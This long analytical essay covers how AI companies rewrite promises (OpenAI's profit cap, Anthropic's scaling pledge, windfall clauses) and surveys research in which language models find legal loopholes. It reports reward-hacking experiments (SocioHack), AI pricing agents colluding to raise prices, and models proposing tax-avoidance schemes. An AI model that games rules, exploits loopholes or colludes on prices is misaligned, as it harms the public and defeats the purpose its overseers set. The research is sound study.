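The two arrangements break even at 300/(1 − 0.26), or about $405 billion. Below that, the Foundation gains from the change, and above it the other shareholders do. At $1 trillion, the change moves $440 billion from the Foundation to Microsoft, employees and other investors. The cap existed to give the public a claim on extraordinary success, and the public gave up part of that claim in exchange for a share of any ordinary success.

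The table assumes that OpenAI would earn just as much with the cap as without it, which OpenAI disputes. If the cap had scared off investors and held total payouts to $500 billion, the non-profit would have received $200 billion, less than the $260 billion it would get from 26% of $1 trillion without the cap. But if OpenAI pays out $5 trillion without the cap, the non-profit will be better off only if the capped company would have paid out less than $1.6 trillion.

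The table also leaves out the non-profit's capped stake under the old rules and the warrant it received under the new ones. The warrant entitles the Foundation to extra shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The number of shares rises with the price, so the Foundation would get back some of the gains from a very large success, but OpenAI's public description doesn't include the formula.

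### What the Foundation's stake is worth

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, or about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By this measure it is the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

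The stake has probably grown in value since then. In November 2026 new investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI had not confirmed the figure when The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) appeared. A 26% stake at that valuation would be worth $325 billion, but issuing new shares shrinks existing shareholders' percentages. Investors in the March round put in $122 billion for about 14% of the company. If the Foundation's share shrank in proportion, the Foundation would now own about 22%, worth roughly $280 billion.

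People benefit only when the Foundation spends money, and in 2025 it gave about $41 million in grants. It received its shares only in late October, so it is too early to accuse it of hoarding. A fairer test will be how quickly it spends the $25 billion that *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) said the Foundation would commit to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI.

### The conditions set by two attorneys general

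Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, then attorney general, began reviewing the plan in October 2024 and hired a financial adviser to examine it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she obtained. The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's safety committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

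California obtained similar terms in a memorandum signed by OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). OpenAI must give the state at least 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change in the company's mission or in who controls it. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the non-profit's expense.

Both states paid most attention to control and safety. Neither required OpenAI to keep the profit cap.

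The promise of control can still change. Under the memorandum, the non-profit is guaranteed control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can decide to give up. The attorney general would probably receive notice first, but that notice wouldn't give the attorney general a veto. To stop the board, the state might have to go to court within three weeks. However, the memorandum itself can end only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI can't rewrite it alone.

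In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, but it soon reinstated him after virtually all of OpenAI's employees supported him. The episode shows how hard it can be to use a formal power against the people who run a business. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company, but this overlooks Altman's dismissal. When the deal closed, every director of the Foundation except the chair of its safety committee also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that one of those directors would leave the company's board within a year.

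### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024. He accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission, sought as much as $150 billion and asked the court to undo the restructuring, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit, says court never ruled on core allegations*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers said the company had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a non-profit.

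Musk was an awkward person to defend the charity, though his legal argument could still have been right. He owns a rival AI company, and in early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit arm of OpenAI or merging OpenAI into Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

In May 2026 a jury advised that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jurors were instructed to stop if they reached that conclusion, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise (Mondaq, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, 2026). By October Musk had asked for a final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal, but the judge had not granted one and he had not yet appealed. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still proceeding, alongside an attempt at mediation.

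Deadlines for filing a lawsuit could be a problem whenever a company changes a promise gradually. OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped investor returns in 2019, took large investments from Microsoft and then removed the cap in 2025. A donor who sues over the first step may be unable to show much harm, but one who waits to see where the steps lead may lose the right to challenge the early ones. The attorneys general avoided this problem by reviewing the 2025 change before it happened.

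### A promise with someone on the other side

The windfall clause is meant to make a promise of this kind harder to withdraw. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies sign it as a contract before anyone knew which company would succeed.

The trigger is a company's annual profit as a share of the world's total economic output, so the threshold rises as the world economy grows. The proposal includes an illustrative set of rates, which work like income tax bands. With world output at a round $100 trillion, they would be:

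| Annual profit | Share of world output | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above $10 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

A company with a profit of $500 billion, far more than any company has ever made, would owe 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion. At $2 trillion it would owe $9 billion from the second band and $200 billion from the third, a total of $209 billion. The clause would therefore have a large effect only if one company came to earn a noticeable fraction of the world's income.

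Even a selfish company might sign. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of the clause under English law, repeats the original proposal's argument that signing would earn public goodwill, attract researchers with ethical concerns and reduce political risk, all for a small chance of having to pay. The company might later want to escape the clause for the same selfish reasons, because by then it would already have had most of the benefits.

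Enforcement depends on having another party to the contract, such as a charity that would receive the money. OpenAI could drop its cap if its own board and investors agreed and the attorneys general didn't object. Under a windfall clause, the company would need the charity's consent for a similar change, and the charity could sue. This protection would be weak if the company chose the charity's trustees, since friendly trustees might accept less.

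Suing may not work well either. According to the analysis of English law, ordinary damages would probably not compensate the charity properly, and judges often couldn't order the company to keep its promise. The analysis describes this as a serious problem without an easy fix.

### Ways out of a windfall clause, and how to close them

The simplest way for a developer to escape its promise is to move the profitable AI system to another company in the same group. Drafters can counter this by counting the profits of all affiliates together, as in the invented profit rule, and by requiring the developer to act in good faith. English judges have often read good faith duties narrowly, so the English analysis recommends also stating the contract's purpose at the start and adding specific bans.

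Selling the system to an unrelated company is harder to deal with, because the system's profits would no longer appear in the group's accounts. Shareholders might press for a sale if the buyer would pay more for a system free of the clause. One proposal would require the developer to notify the charity before it transfers important technology in exchange for shares. Even a day's notice would give the charity a chance to ask a judge to stop the deal. The contract could also make any buyer take on the promise, although a buyer would then pay less.

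A developer may also sell early technology before anyone knows how valuable it will become. A duty of good faith wouldn't help, because the developer would have done nothing dishonest. A notice rule might help, but only if the charity could recognise an important technology before its price rose.

Under the English analysis, a company couldn't escape its obligation by paying dividends early. Companies in England pay dividends out of profits, so paying a dividend doesn't reduce the profit. If a company earns $2 trillion and immediately pays all of it to shareholders, it still owes $209 billion. Drafters can remove any doubt by defining profit as the amount before payments to shareholders. The charity would also want to be paid before shareholders, since a company that has paid out all its cash may be unable to meet its obligation.

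Changing jurisdiction could matter more. The parties to a contract can choose which country's law governs it when they sign, and a developer would prefer a country whose courts interpret its duties narrowly. The English analysis advises developers elsewhere not to choose English law, and suggests that English developers look for a better option abroad. Moving the company's headquarters later wouldn't by itself change the governing law.

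Companies might also escape the clause through competition law. If many developers adopt it together and publicise it, a regulator might decide that they have agreed to restrict competition, which would make the contracts void. In Britain the fine can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A company with $3 trillion in turnover and $2 trillion in profit would be fined at most $300 billion but would avoid paying $209 billion every year under the clause, so it might have little reason to contest the decision. A government that would rather tax the profits could also welcome it. The English analysis considers this outcome unlikely and recommends asking the regulator for an informal opinion in advance.

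Developers might also hold back production to keep profits below a threshold, but the incentive to do so seems weak. In the 20% band, a company still keeps 80 cents of every extra dollar, so it would usually prefer to earn more.

### Windfalls that cross borders

No AI company has yet earned a windfall on this scale, so the best evidence about what companies do with one comes from other industries. *The global allocation of extractive windfalls* (Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2025) studies mining, oil and gas companies. When the world price of copper or oil jumps, these companies can make huge extra profits without doing anything differently.

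The researchers mainly used reports in which large multinational groups list their profits, sales and employees by country. The groups in the sample produce about 35% of multinationals' oil, gas and minerals. The researchers compared how profits in different countries changed when the price of each group's main product rose.

For every extra dollar of group profit, about 20 cents appeared in tax havens and 80 to 88 cents in the countries where the companies extract. Profits in other countries didn't rise. The subsidiaries in tax havens didn't sell more to outside customers, which suggests that their extra profit came from transactions within the group. Losses tended to stay in the producing countries. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler estimate that companies shifted an average of $26.5 billion a year in windfall profits to tax havens, and $108 billion in 2021.

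Governments of resource-rich countries still received about 41 cents more for each extra dollar of windfall profit. Many of these countries charge royalties or special taxes on extraction, which are harder to avoid than an ordinary profits tax because companies can't move a mine to another country.

An AI company isn't tied to a mine and can transfer the legal rights to a model from one subsidiary to another by contract, so it might be able to shift more than 20 cents in the dollar, although the study doesn't measure how much more. This is a strong reason not to rely on one country's tax alone to share out the gains from AI, but a much weaker objection to a windfall clause. Moving profit from a mining country to Switzerland changes which government can tax it, but the group's worldwide profit stays the same, and a well-drafted clause would count all of it.

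### Anthropic's promise to pause

Safety promises can be expensive too. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. Unlike a windfall clause, the policy was not a contract with anyone outside the company, so Anthropic could change it alone.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version also added published safety plans and regular risk reports.

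The previous version of the pledge already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, but required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can justify carrying on just because a rival is close behind.

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would not make the world safer. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. If the most careful company stops, less careful ones may take its customers and lead the field.

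Whether Kaplan is right depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose three developers each create a separate 1% chance of a catastrophe this year, for a total risk of about 3%. If one pauses and the others carry on unchanged, the risk falls to about 2%. But if the other two speed up and each creates a 1.5% risk, the total is about 3% again. His argument depends on something like the second case, and nobody has good measurements of how much rivals would speed up.

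Critics object that the change shifts risk onto the public. If Anthropic continues with inadequate safeguards, it keeps its revenue and its place in the race, while people who never agreed to the risk share it. The old pledge put more of the burden on Anthropic, since a pause would have lost it money and customers. The change also lets every developer use the others as a reason to continue. If each will pause only when it has a clear lead, none will pause in a close race, even if all of them think that stopping would be wise.

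But keeping the old wording might have been worse if Anthropic didn't intend to follow it, because legislators and employees could have relied on a pause that would never happen. By changing the policy openly, Anthropic at least showed them that voluntary promises would not be enough. Still, it had received credit for the stronger promise for more than two years, and it can't give back the trust or the recruits it gained in that time.

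### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. First it must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's.

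OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new position in one way, because it requires a rival to have released a dangerous system, not just to be close behind. The promise to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response. But that is a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards, and two companies with such clauses could each cite the other's latest reduction to justify their own.

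OpenAI also makes these judgements itself. In the example of three developers, each could argue that its own 1% risk adds little to the 2% that already exists. The test would be more demanding if someone outside the company had to agree that the overall risk had not risen.

The conditions from the two attorneys general help a little, because the non-profit's safety committee can still stop a release even if OpenAI lowers its requirements. OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require notice of changes to the Preparedness Framework.

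### What a few cases can show

OpenAI's cap and Anthropic's pledge show that AI companies can rewrite important promises, including ones that helped to define the companies. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, because journalists report when a famous company abandons a commitment but rarely when a company keeps one for ten years. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to list companies' promises when they are made and later check every one.

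The cases also don't establish why the companies changed course. Both companies blamed competition, and may have been sincere. Investors may also have pushed for the changes, or the leaders may have wanted more money and influence. Each promise became more expensive to keep as the company grew and its rivals caught up, so any of these motives would have led to the same decision at about the same time.

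## Experiments in which AI systems find loopholes

A company that can't rewrite a rule can still look for loopholes in it, but this usually requires expensive experts. Many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, according to *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). If an AI system could do the same work for a few dollars, loopholes that are now too small or obscure to be worth a lawyer's time would become profitable. Lawmakers could also use AI to find the loopholes first.

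Experiments show that AI systems can already propose many loopholes that people have found before. It is much less clear whether they can reliably find new ones, or who would gain most if they could.

### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, to test whether a language model would find loopholes without being asked. They reasoned that laws resemble the rewards developers use to train AI systems, because both define success but leave part of the purpose unwritten. Reward hacking might therefore extend to laws.

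Thirty-two of the systems are historical. Each comes from a real set of rules, such as the American rules on share trading by company insiders, in which people found loopholes that somebody later closed. The researchers removed these fixes, or patches, and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems are synthetic. A language model invented rules around a known type of weakness, such as a threshold that people can stop just short of, and human annotators refined them. The last 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, with the same structure but in settings such as a magical academy, so that the model being tested can't recognise a real institution.

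The main model that Liu and colleagues trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is small by current standards, and anyone can download it. It receives a description of the rules, its role, the scoring rule and the patches made so far. In a system about airline tickets, for example, it plays a traveller who earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. It doesn't receive the list of actions the simulator recognises or the rules for what each action causes.

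In each round, Qwen writes six plans in ordinary language. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the simulator, translates each plan into actions from the hidden list, works out their effects and adds up the points.

A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. A valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the previous record, plus up to 1 more depending on how its score ranks within the group. A record-breaking plan that ranks first therefore earns 1 + 1 = 2, and a valid plan that doesn't beat the record and ranks halfway down earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Training then makes Qwen more likely to write plans like those that beat the group's average.

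Gemini also writes a patch for every loophole that worked, and Qwen has to follow it from the next round on, so Qwen can't keep earning rewards with the same trick. After ten rounds, Qwen has written 60 plans for each system.

### What the trained model found

Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of real patches that matched at least one of the model's strategies, and precision, the share of its strategies that matched a real patch. On the historical systems, the trained model had a recall of 61.25% and a precision of 90.85%. At that recall, the model would find about six of the real patches in a system with ten, such as the airline one.

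The untrained model did nearly as well. When the researchers asked it for 60 plans at once, its recall was 53.75% and its precision 84.34%. Training added 7.5 points of recall, so the model already had most of the ability. The untrained result may matter more for judging how easy loopholes are to find, because asking a downloadable model for 60 plans is far easier than building a simulator and training a model in it.

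The table gives recall for the four methods the researchers compared. "Repeated prompting" showed the untrained model each new patch, and "evolutionary search" kept the best plans and used a language model to combine and alter them.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans in one pass | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
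| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

The trained model came a close second on the synthetic systems and third on the fictional ones, where it scored 8.5 points below the untrained model's single pass. Liu and colleagues explain that each of these invented systems has one main planted loophole, which leaves little else to find. This would explain equal scores better than it explains the trained model's lower ones.

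Chance may also explain some of the differences. When the researchers tried various training settings on the insider-trading rules, recall varied between 30% and 60% with no clear pattern.

Four other downloadable models, trained in the same way, reached between 46% and 52% recall on the historical systems, so the ability is not unique to Qwen. But all four scored lower than Qwen did before training, and the published comparison omits their own scores from before training, so it doesn't show how much the training helped them.

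The usual safeguards did little. When the researchers bluntly told the model to hack the system and find a loophole, it often refused. It almost never refused when they asked for a high score, although many of the resulting plans exploited loopholes. When they asked the model to review its own discoveries, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. Making the penalties in the scoring rule up to 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but barely changed recall, probably because larger penalties don't affect a plan that never triggers them, just as they don't affect a company using a lawful loophole.

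### Did the model discover these loopholes or remember them?

Qwen had the exact scoring rules, and its training rewarded record scores and blocked every trick that had already worked, but nobody told it to look for loopholes. A person under those conditions would soon look for them too. The result applies best to a company that trains an AI system on profit, sales or some other outcome without asking how the system achieves it. According to Harvard Magazine, Bruce Schneier worries more about this sort of accidental hacking than about people who tell an AI system to find loopholes.

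A bigger problem is that Qwen's training data may have included descriptions of the historical loopholes, since people had written about them in news reports, forums and policy documents. One of its airline plans lists "hidden city" ticketing by name (booking a cheaper flight that connects in the city you want, then skipping the last leg). It also lists booking in a browser's incognito mode, which is common advice on travel websites. That single plan matched nine of the ten real patches, but it reads more like a list of known tips than an invention.

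The drug-patent system has the same problem. In the United States, a brand-name drug maker can sue a cheaper rival and delay the rival's approval for 30 months. The first patch in the experiment stopped companies from using several of these delays in a row, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited payments to rivals for staying off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches addressed tactics such as moving patients to a slightly different product, which Congress has debated but not banned.

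This single example doesn't establish that a model worked out decades of reform for itself. The reforms and proposals were all public, and both Qwen and Gemini, which wrote the patches, may have known the history. Liu and colleagues call the matching order a tendency rather than a guarantee.

The fictional systems, such as a magical academy, are better evidence that the model isn't simply remembering loopholes, because no news report describes theirs. The untrained model still found 60.60% of the patches planted in them. But these systems follow ten familiar types of weakness from published research, so the result rules out memory of particular cases, not of general tricks. Human tax advisers also rely on general tricks, so these may be all a company needs.

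Liu and colleagues also found that a model trained only on the historical systems did better on the invented ones than a model trained on the invented ones. The best saved version led by more than 15 points. This suggests that Qwen learned a general skill, although choosing the best of several versions inflates the lead, as it does in public rankings.

Evidence of new loopholes is weaker. After Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of the trained model's historical strategies matched no known patch. They count this as a measure of novelty, but a strategy can also fail to match because it exploits nothing or wouldn't work. They accept that someone would have to check whether such strategies are feasible.

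### What the human checks settle

Gemini scored the plans, wrote the patches and judged which plans matched the real ones. If it scored plans in odd ways, Qwen might have learned to get high scores without learning much about the rules. The researchers therefore asked people to check some of Gemini's work.

Two people independently reviewed 100 of Gemini's matching decisions on the historical systems, and a third settled their disagreements. Gemini agreed with the final answer in 93 cases. Guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, so the standard measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, is

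(0.93 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.86,

which is high. In three of the seven errors, Gemini gave credit to a plan that simply obeyed the later rule, for instance by removing pre-ticked consent boxes.

Gemini's individual decisions were therefore mostly sound, but a patch counts as found if any one plan matches it, so the chance of a false match grows with the number of plans. If Gemini wrongly matches 1% of unrelated plans and its errors are independent, a patch that it compares with 30 such plans has a 26% chance of being wrongly counted as found. The real error rate can't be estimated from the sample, because the researchers chose equal numbers of matches and non-matches.

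Reviewers also checked how Gemini had translated 64 plans into actions. Each plan had two reviewers, and 115 of their 128 verdicts (89.8%) were favourable. The result was weaker for the 46 plans in which Gemini had recorded at least one action, where both reviewers accepted only 74% of the translations. A mistake in one of these translations could reward the wrong plan.

In another test, without human reviewers, the researchers asked the policy model, Qwen, to predict which of two plans Gemini would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. This makes it less likely that Qwen had merely learned what Gemini scores highly, but doesn't rule it out, because training can teach a model behavior that earns rewards without making it better at predicting them.

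None of these tests compared the simulated consequences with real ones. If a simulator underestimates how often airlines notice skipped flights, a plan that involves skipping one can score well but fail in practice. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence that training can produce this behaviour, not as an estimate of economic damage.

### Asking AI for tax schemes directly

In some earlier work, researchers explicitly asked AI systems to find loopholes. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors prepared 36 known American tax strategies, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. Public descriptions leave out important details, so an expert spent at least nine hours on each strategy, which comes to more than $300,000 of work at $1,000 an hour.

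For each strategy, the researchers gave two models the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but not the steps. A tax expert graded the models' plans. OpenAI's o1-preview got the top grade, for a plan that works legally and makes commercial sense, in 11 of 36 attempts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it in 7.

One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. Suppose a shared fund buys two linked bets, one of which gains $100 whenever the other loses $100. A taxpayer who owns 90% of the fund takes $90 of the loss when the fund sells the losing bet. Other investors then add money until the taxpayer owns 10%, and the fund sells the winning bet. The taxpayer reports a $90 loss and a $10 gain, although the fund broke even. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and tax documents and found no earlier version of the plan. This is better evidence of invention than anything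 in the SocioHack experiment, but it is a single case, and a court might reject the plan.

The models were worse at recognising bad plans. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could no longer work. OpenAI's o3 still called 12 of them viable, and Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 viable. In a separate test, the models' grades for AI-written strategies agreed poorly with the expert's.

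Because the models check plans poorly, experts still have to check them, which limits how much AI lowers the cost of finding a loophole. Suppose a model writes 100 plans for almost nothing and an expert spends two hours checking each, at $1,000 an hour, for a total of $200,000. If 30 plans work, which is close to o1-preview's success rate, each loophole costs about $6,700. But the researchers had given o1-preview the right laws for a goal they knew was achievable. If only one plan in 100 works in an open-ended search, the loophole costs $200,000, which a multinational could easily afford but a corner shop could not. The models in this study are also old, and newer ones may be much better at both writing and checking plans.

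In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025), a search program tried different ways of arranging a multinational's subsidiaries under tax and company laws that people had written as code. A language model only translated the user's words into formal rules. The researchers compared arrangements that ran the same business in the same countries, so a large difference in profit after tax suggested a loophole. The most profitable arrangements relied heavily on two Dutch provisions, and the program reconstructed the main features of the tax avoidance scheme known as the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich".

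The researchers already knew of that scheme and had chosen it as their test case. Their method is easier to check than a chatbot's answer because every step follows from a written rule. But even large language models did not translate laws into computer code reliably enough, so people would still have to do much of that work for a whole tax code.

Liu and colleagues also cite *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is about pricing rather than loopholes in a legal text. The researchers told AI agents to maximise profit over either a long or a short period, then had them repeatedly set prices in competition with each other. Two agents with long-term goals settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, without the explicit agreement that competition authorities usually look for.

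The effect was fragile. The mark-up fell to 10% when one agent cared only about the short term, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. With three long-term agents it rose to 36%, but with five it fell to 3%. These were laboratory markets, and real companies may use more varied systems. If many sellers bought the same pricing agent from one developer, their market would be more like the experiment in which prices stayed high.

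### Schneier's argument about tax and finance

Schneier (2021) argued in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that a tax code works somewhat like software, because it takes in facts about a taxpayer and produces a bill. An AI system that can search software for flaws might therefore be able to search the tax code for loopholes. He predicted that AI would increase the speed, scale and scope of the hacking of systems such as the tax code, and doubted that the American tax authority could deal with dozens of new loopholes, let alone thousands.

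Schneier returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he expects such models to be just as good at finding tax loopholes. He is confident that big investment banks are already looking for them in secret, but gives no evidence.

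Loopholes in laws are harder to test than flaws in software, an important weakness in the comparison. A hacker can run an attack and see at once whether it worked, while a tax adviser may wait years to learn whether a court will accept a scheme. SocioHack removed this difficulty by giving the model a score after every plan. Schneier partly recognised the problem in 2021, when he wrote that an AI system needs formal rules, a clear goal and feedback on its attempts, and that the ambiguity of most human rules would protect them for a while. Today's language models can read ambiguous laws that nobody has turned into code, but they still have no way to check how a judge will rule.

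Courts can also reject a plan that follows a law's wording but defeats its purpose. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes a German project whose members believe that courts stop most legal exploits this way, but worry that cheap legal reasoning could change how often exploits appear. They say they used language models to find many previously unrecorded gaps in German law. They published only the gaps they thought would do no serious harm, which is a sensible precaution but makes their claim harder for outsiders to assess.

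### Who could exploit the rules first

Frontier developers can use their best models before anyone else, so they could search for gaps in a new AI law, or in their own charters, while regulators still had only older models. This lead might be short. Schneier notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding software flaws, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. But even a few months could be useful, because a company can start using a loophole long before legislators close it.

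Equal access to AI wouldn't mean equal gains. A tax loophole that saves 1% of profit is worth $1 billion to a company with $100 billion in profit and $10,000 to one with $1 million. If finding and checking the loophole costs $200,000, only the larger company gains by looking. If the cost falls to $5,000, both do. A small company might then get some of the advantages that expensive lawyers give to large ones. The government would lose revenue from both, and people with no profits to shelter would gain nothing.

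If AI makes loopholes easier to find, companies that would rather follow a rule's purpose could also face more competitive pressure to exploit them, although none of the experiments tested how real companies would behave.

### Testing laws before they pass

Lawmakers could use the same search to find loopholes in a draft law. The Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* raised this possibility in 2021. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model against a proposed rule before it takes effect, and Fratrič and colleagues want public or private bodies to evaluate every new law openly. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to researchers at the US Internal Revenue Service but published only five, so that their work would help the government more than its opponents.

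For example, a drafter could ask a model to minimise the payment under the invented profit rule. If the model suggested splitting the company in two, the drafter would add the affiliate clause and run the test again. A lawyer would have to check each suggestion, because some would be nonsense.

A test that misses some loopholes can still be worth running. Suppose a draft has ten loopholes and the government's model finds six. A company that uses the same model in the same way will probably find mostly the same six, which the government will already have closed. If the company's model is equally good but finds loopholes independently, it will find about 60% of the remaining four, or two to three. So a government needs models that search in different ways, preferably ones as good as the best that companies have.

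Patching loopholes also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues continued training on five of the historical systems for 100 rounds. In the drug-patent system, the process found 64 loopholes and added 58 patches, and many later plans were the same basic trick adapted to the patches' wording. By the last round, no plans passed in four of the five systems. The patches may have finally worked, but a real law with 58 extra clauses would also burden honest companies, especially small ones.

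A rule meant to close a loophole can also catch people who aren't exploiting it. Fratrič and colleagues had a program learn a rule for identifying tax avoidance from examples it had simulated itself. About one in six of the arrangements the rule flagged were not avoidance by the researchers' definition.

The greater difficulty may be political. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them, because it controls the software and wanted it to be secure. Legislators may disagree about whether a gap in a law is a flaw. Schneier gives the example of carried interest, an American tax loophole that benefits investment managers. Several attempts to close it have failed, which he blames on lobbying. AI could have identified the loophole decades ago without changing the outcome. A lobbyist could also use AI to design a gap that other people's models are unlikely to detect.

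Testing drafts also doesn't fix laws already in force. Schneier expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, once people can test rules before adopting them, but he thinks the transition will be dangerous because many old rules will still have gaps. Governments could test old laws the same way, but they would then need time and votes to amend them.

### What would show which side gains more

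A fair test of whether a model can discover loopholes would use ones it can't have read about. Researchers could give a model the current version of a law, seal its list of predicted loopholes, and check several years later which ones had appeared in court cases or amendments. A quicker version would use laws whose loopholes became public only after the model's training data ended. Tax experts should judge the results, rather than another AI system.

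A government could find out whether AI reviews help lawmakers by choosing at random which draft tax provisions get one. It could then compare how much revenue the reviewed and unreviewed provisions lost to avoidance, and how often legislators had to correct them. Without the random choice, officials would probably review the riskiest provisions, and the reviews might look useless because those provisions had more loopholes to begin with.

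Researchers would also need to know how long loopholes stay open. As a rough guide, the total loss is

number of loopholes × annual loss from each × years until someone closes them.

Suppose companies find ten loopholes a year, each costs the public $100 million annually, and legislators take five years to close one. The loopholes found each year then cost $5 billion before legislators close them. If AI raises the number to 30 and nothing else changes, the cost rises to $15 billion. It would return to $5 billion if legislators closed each loophole in 20 months, or if testing prevented two thirds of the loopholes.

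Tax authorities' lists of abusive schemes could supply some of these figures, but a list could grow because companies were finding more loopholes or because officials were using AI to catch more of them. The date a company first used each scheme would help to distinguish the two. If most newly listed schemes were several years old, officials would be working through a backlog. If most were recent and officials were closing them faster than before, the public's position would probably be improving.

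## Scenarios in which control of advanced AI lets a few set the rules

Powerful actors need loopholes only while someone else makes and enforces the rules. Some researchers worry that advanced AI could let a small group take over that role, either suddenly, by seizing power, or slowly, as governments and companies stop needing most people's work. Neither has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, historical comparisons and expert opinion, which can show how a safeguard might fail but not how likely that is.

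### Whose wishes should a powerful AI serve?

Yudkowsky (2004) raised this worry before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he asked what aim programmers should give an AI far more capable than any human. He wanted to avoid an AI that pursued its programmers' own values, because they would then have hijacked humanity's future, and everyone else would have a motive to fight over who got to program it.

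He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. The AI would estimate the volitions of everyone alive, including how people would influence one another, and act where they strongly agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, it would shut down safely instead of guessing.

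Teams racing to build advanced AI could be less eager to win if they all aimed to build an AI that serves everyone equally. Suppose two teams are equally likely to build the AI first, and control of the future is worth 100 points. If the winner keeps everything, a team that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60% gains 10 points on average, which might tempt it to skip safety work. If both teams would build an AI that serves everyone equally, each gets 50 points whoever wins, so neither gains by hurrying. But this requires each team to trust the other to keep its word, and AI companies have already rewritten much less important promises.

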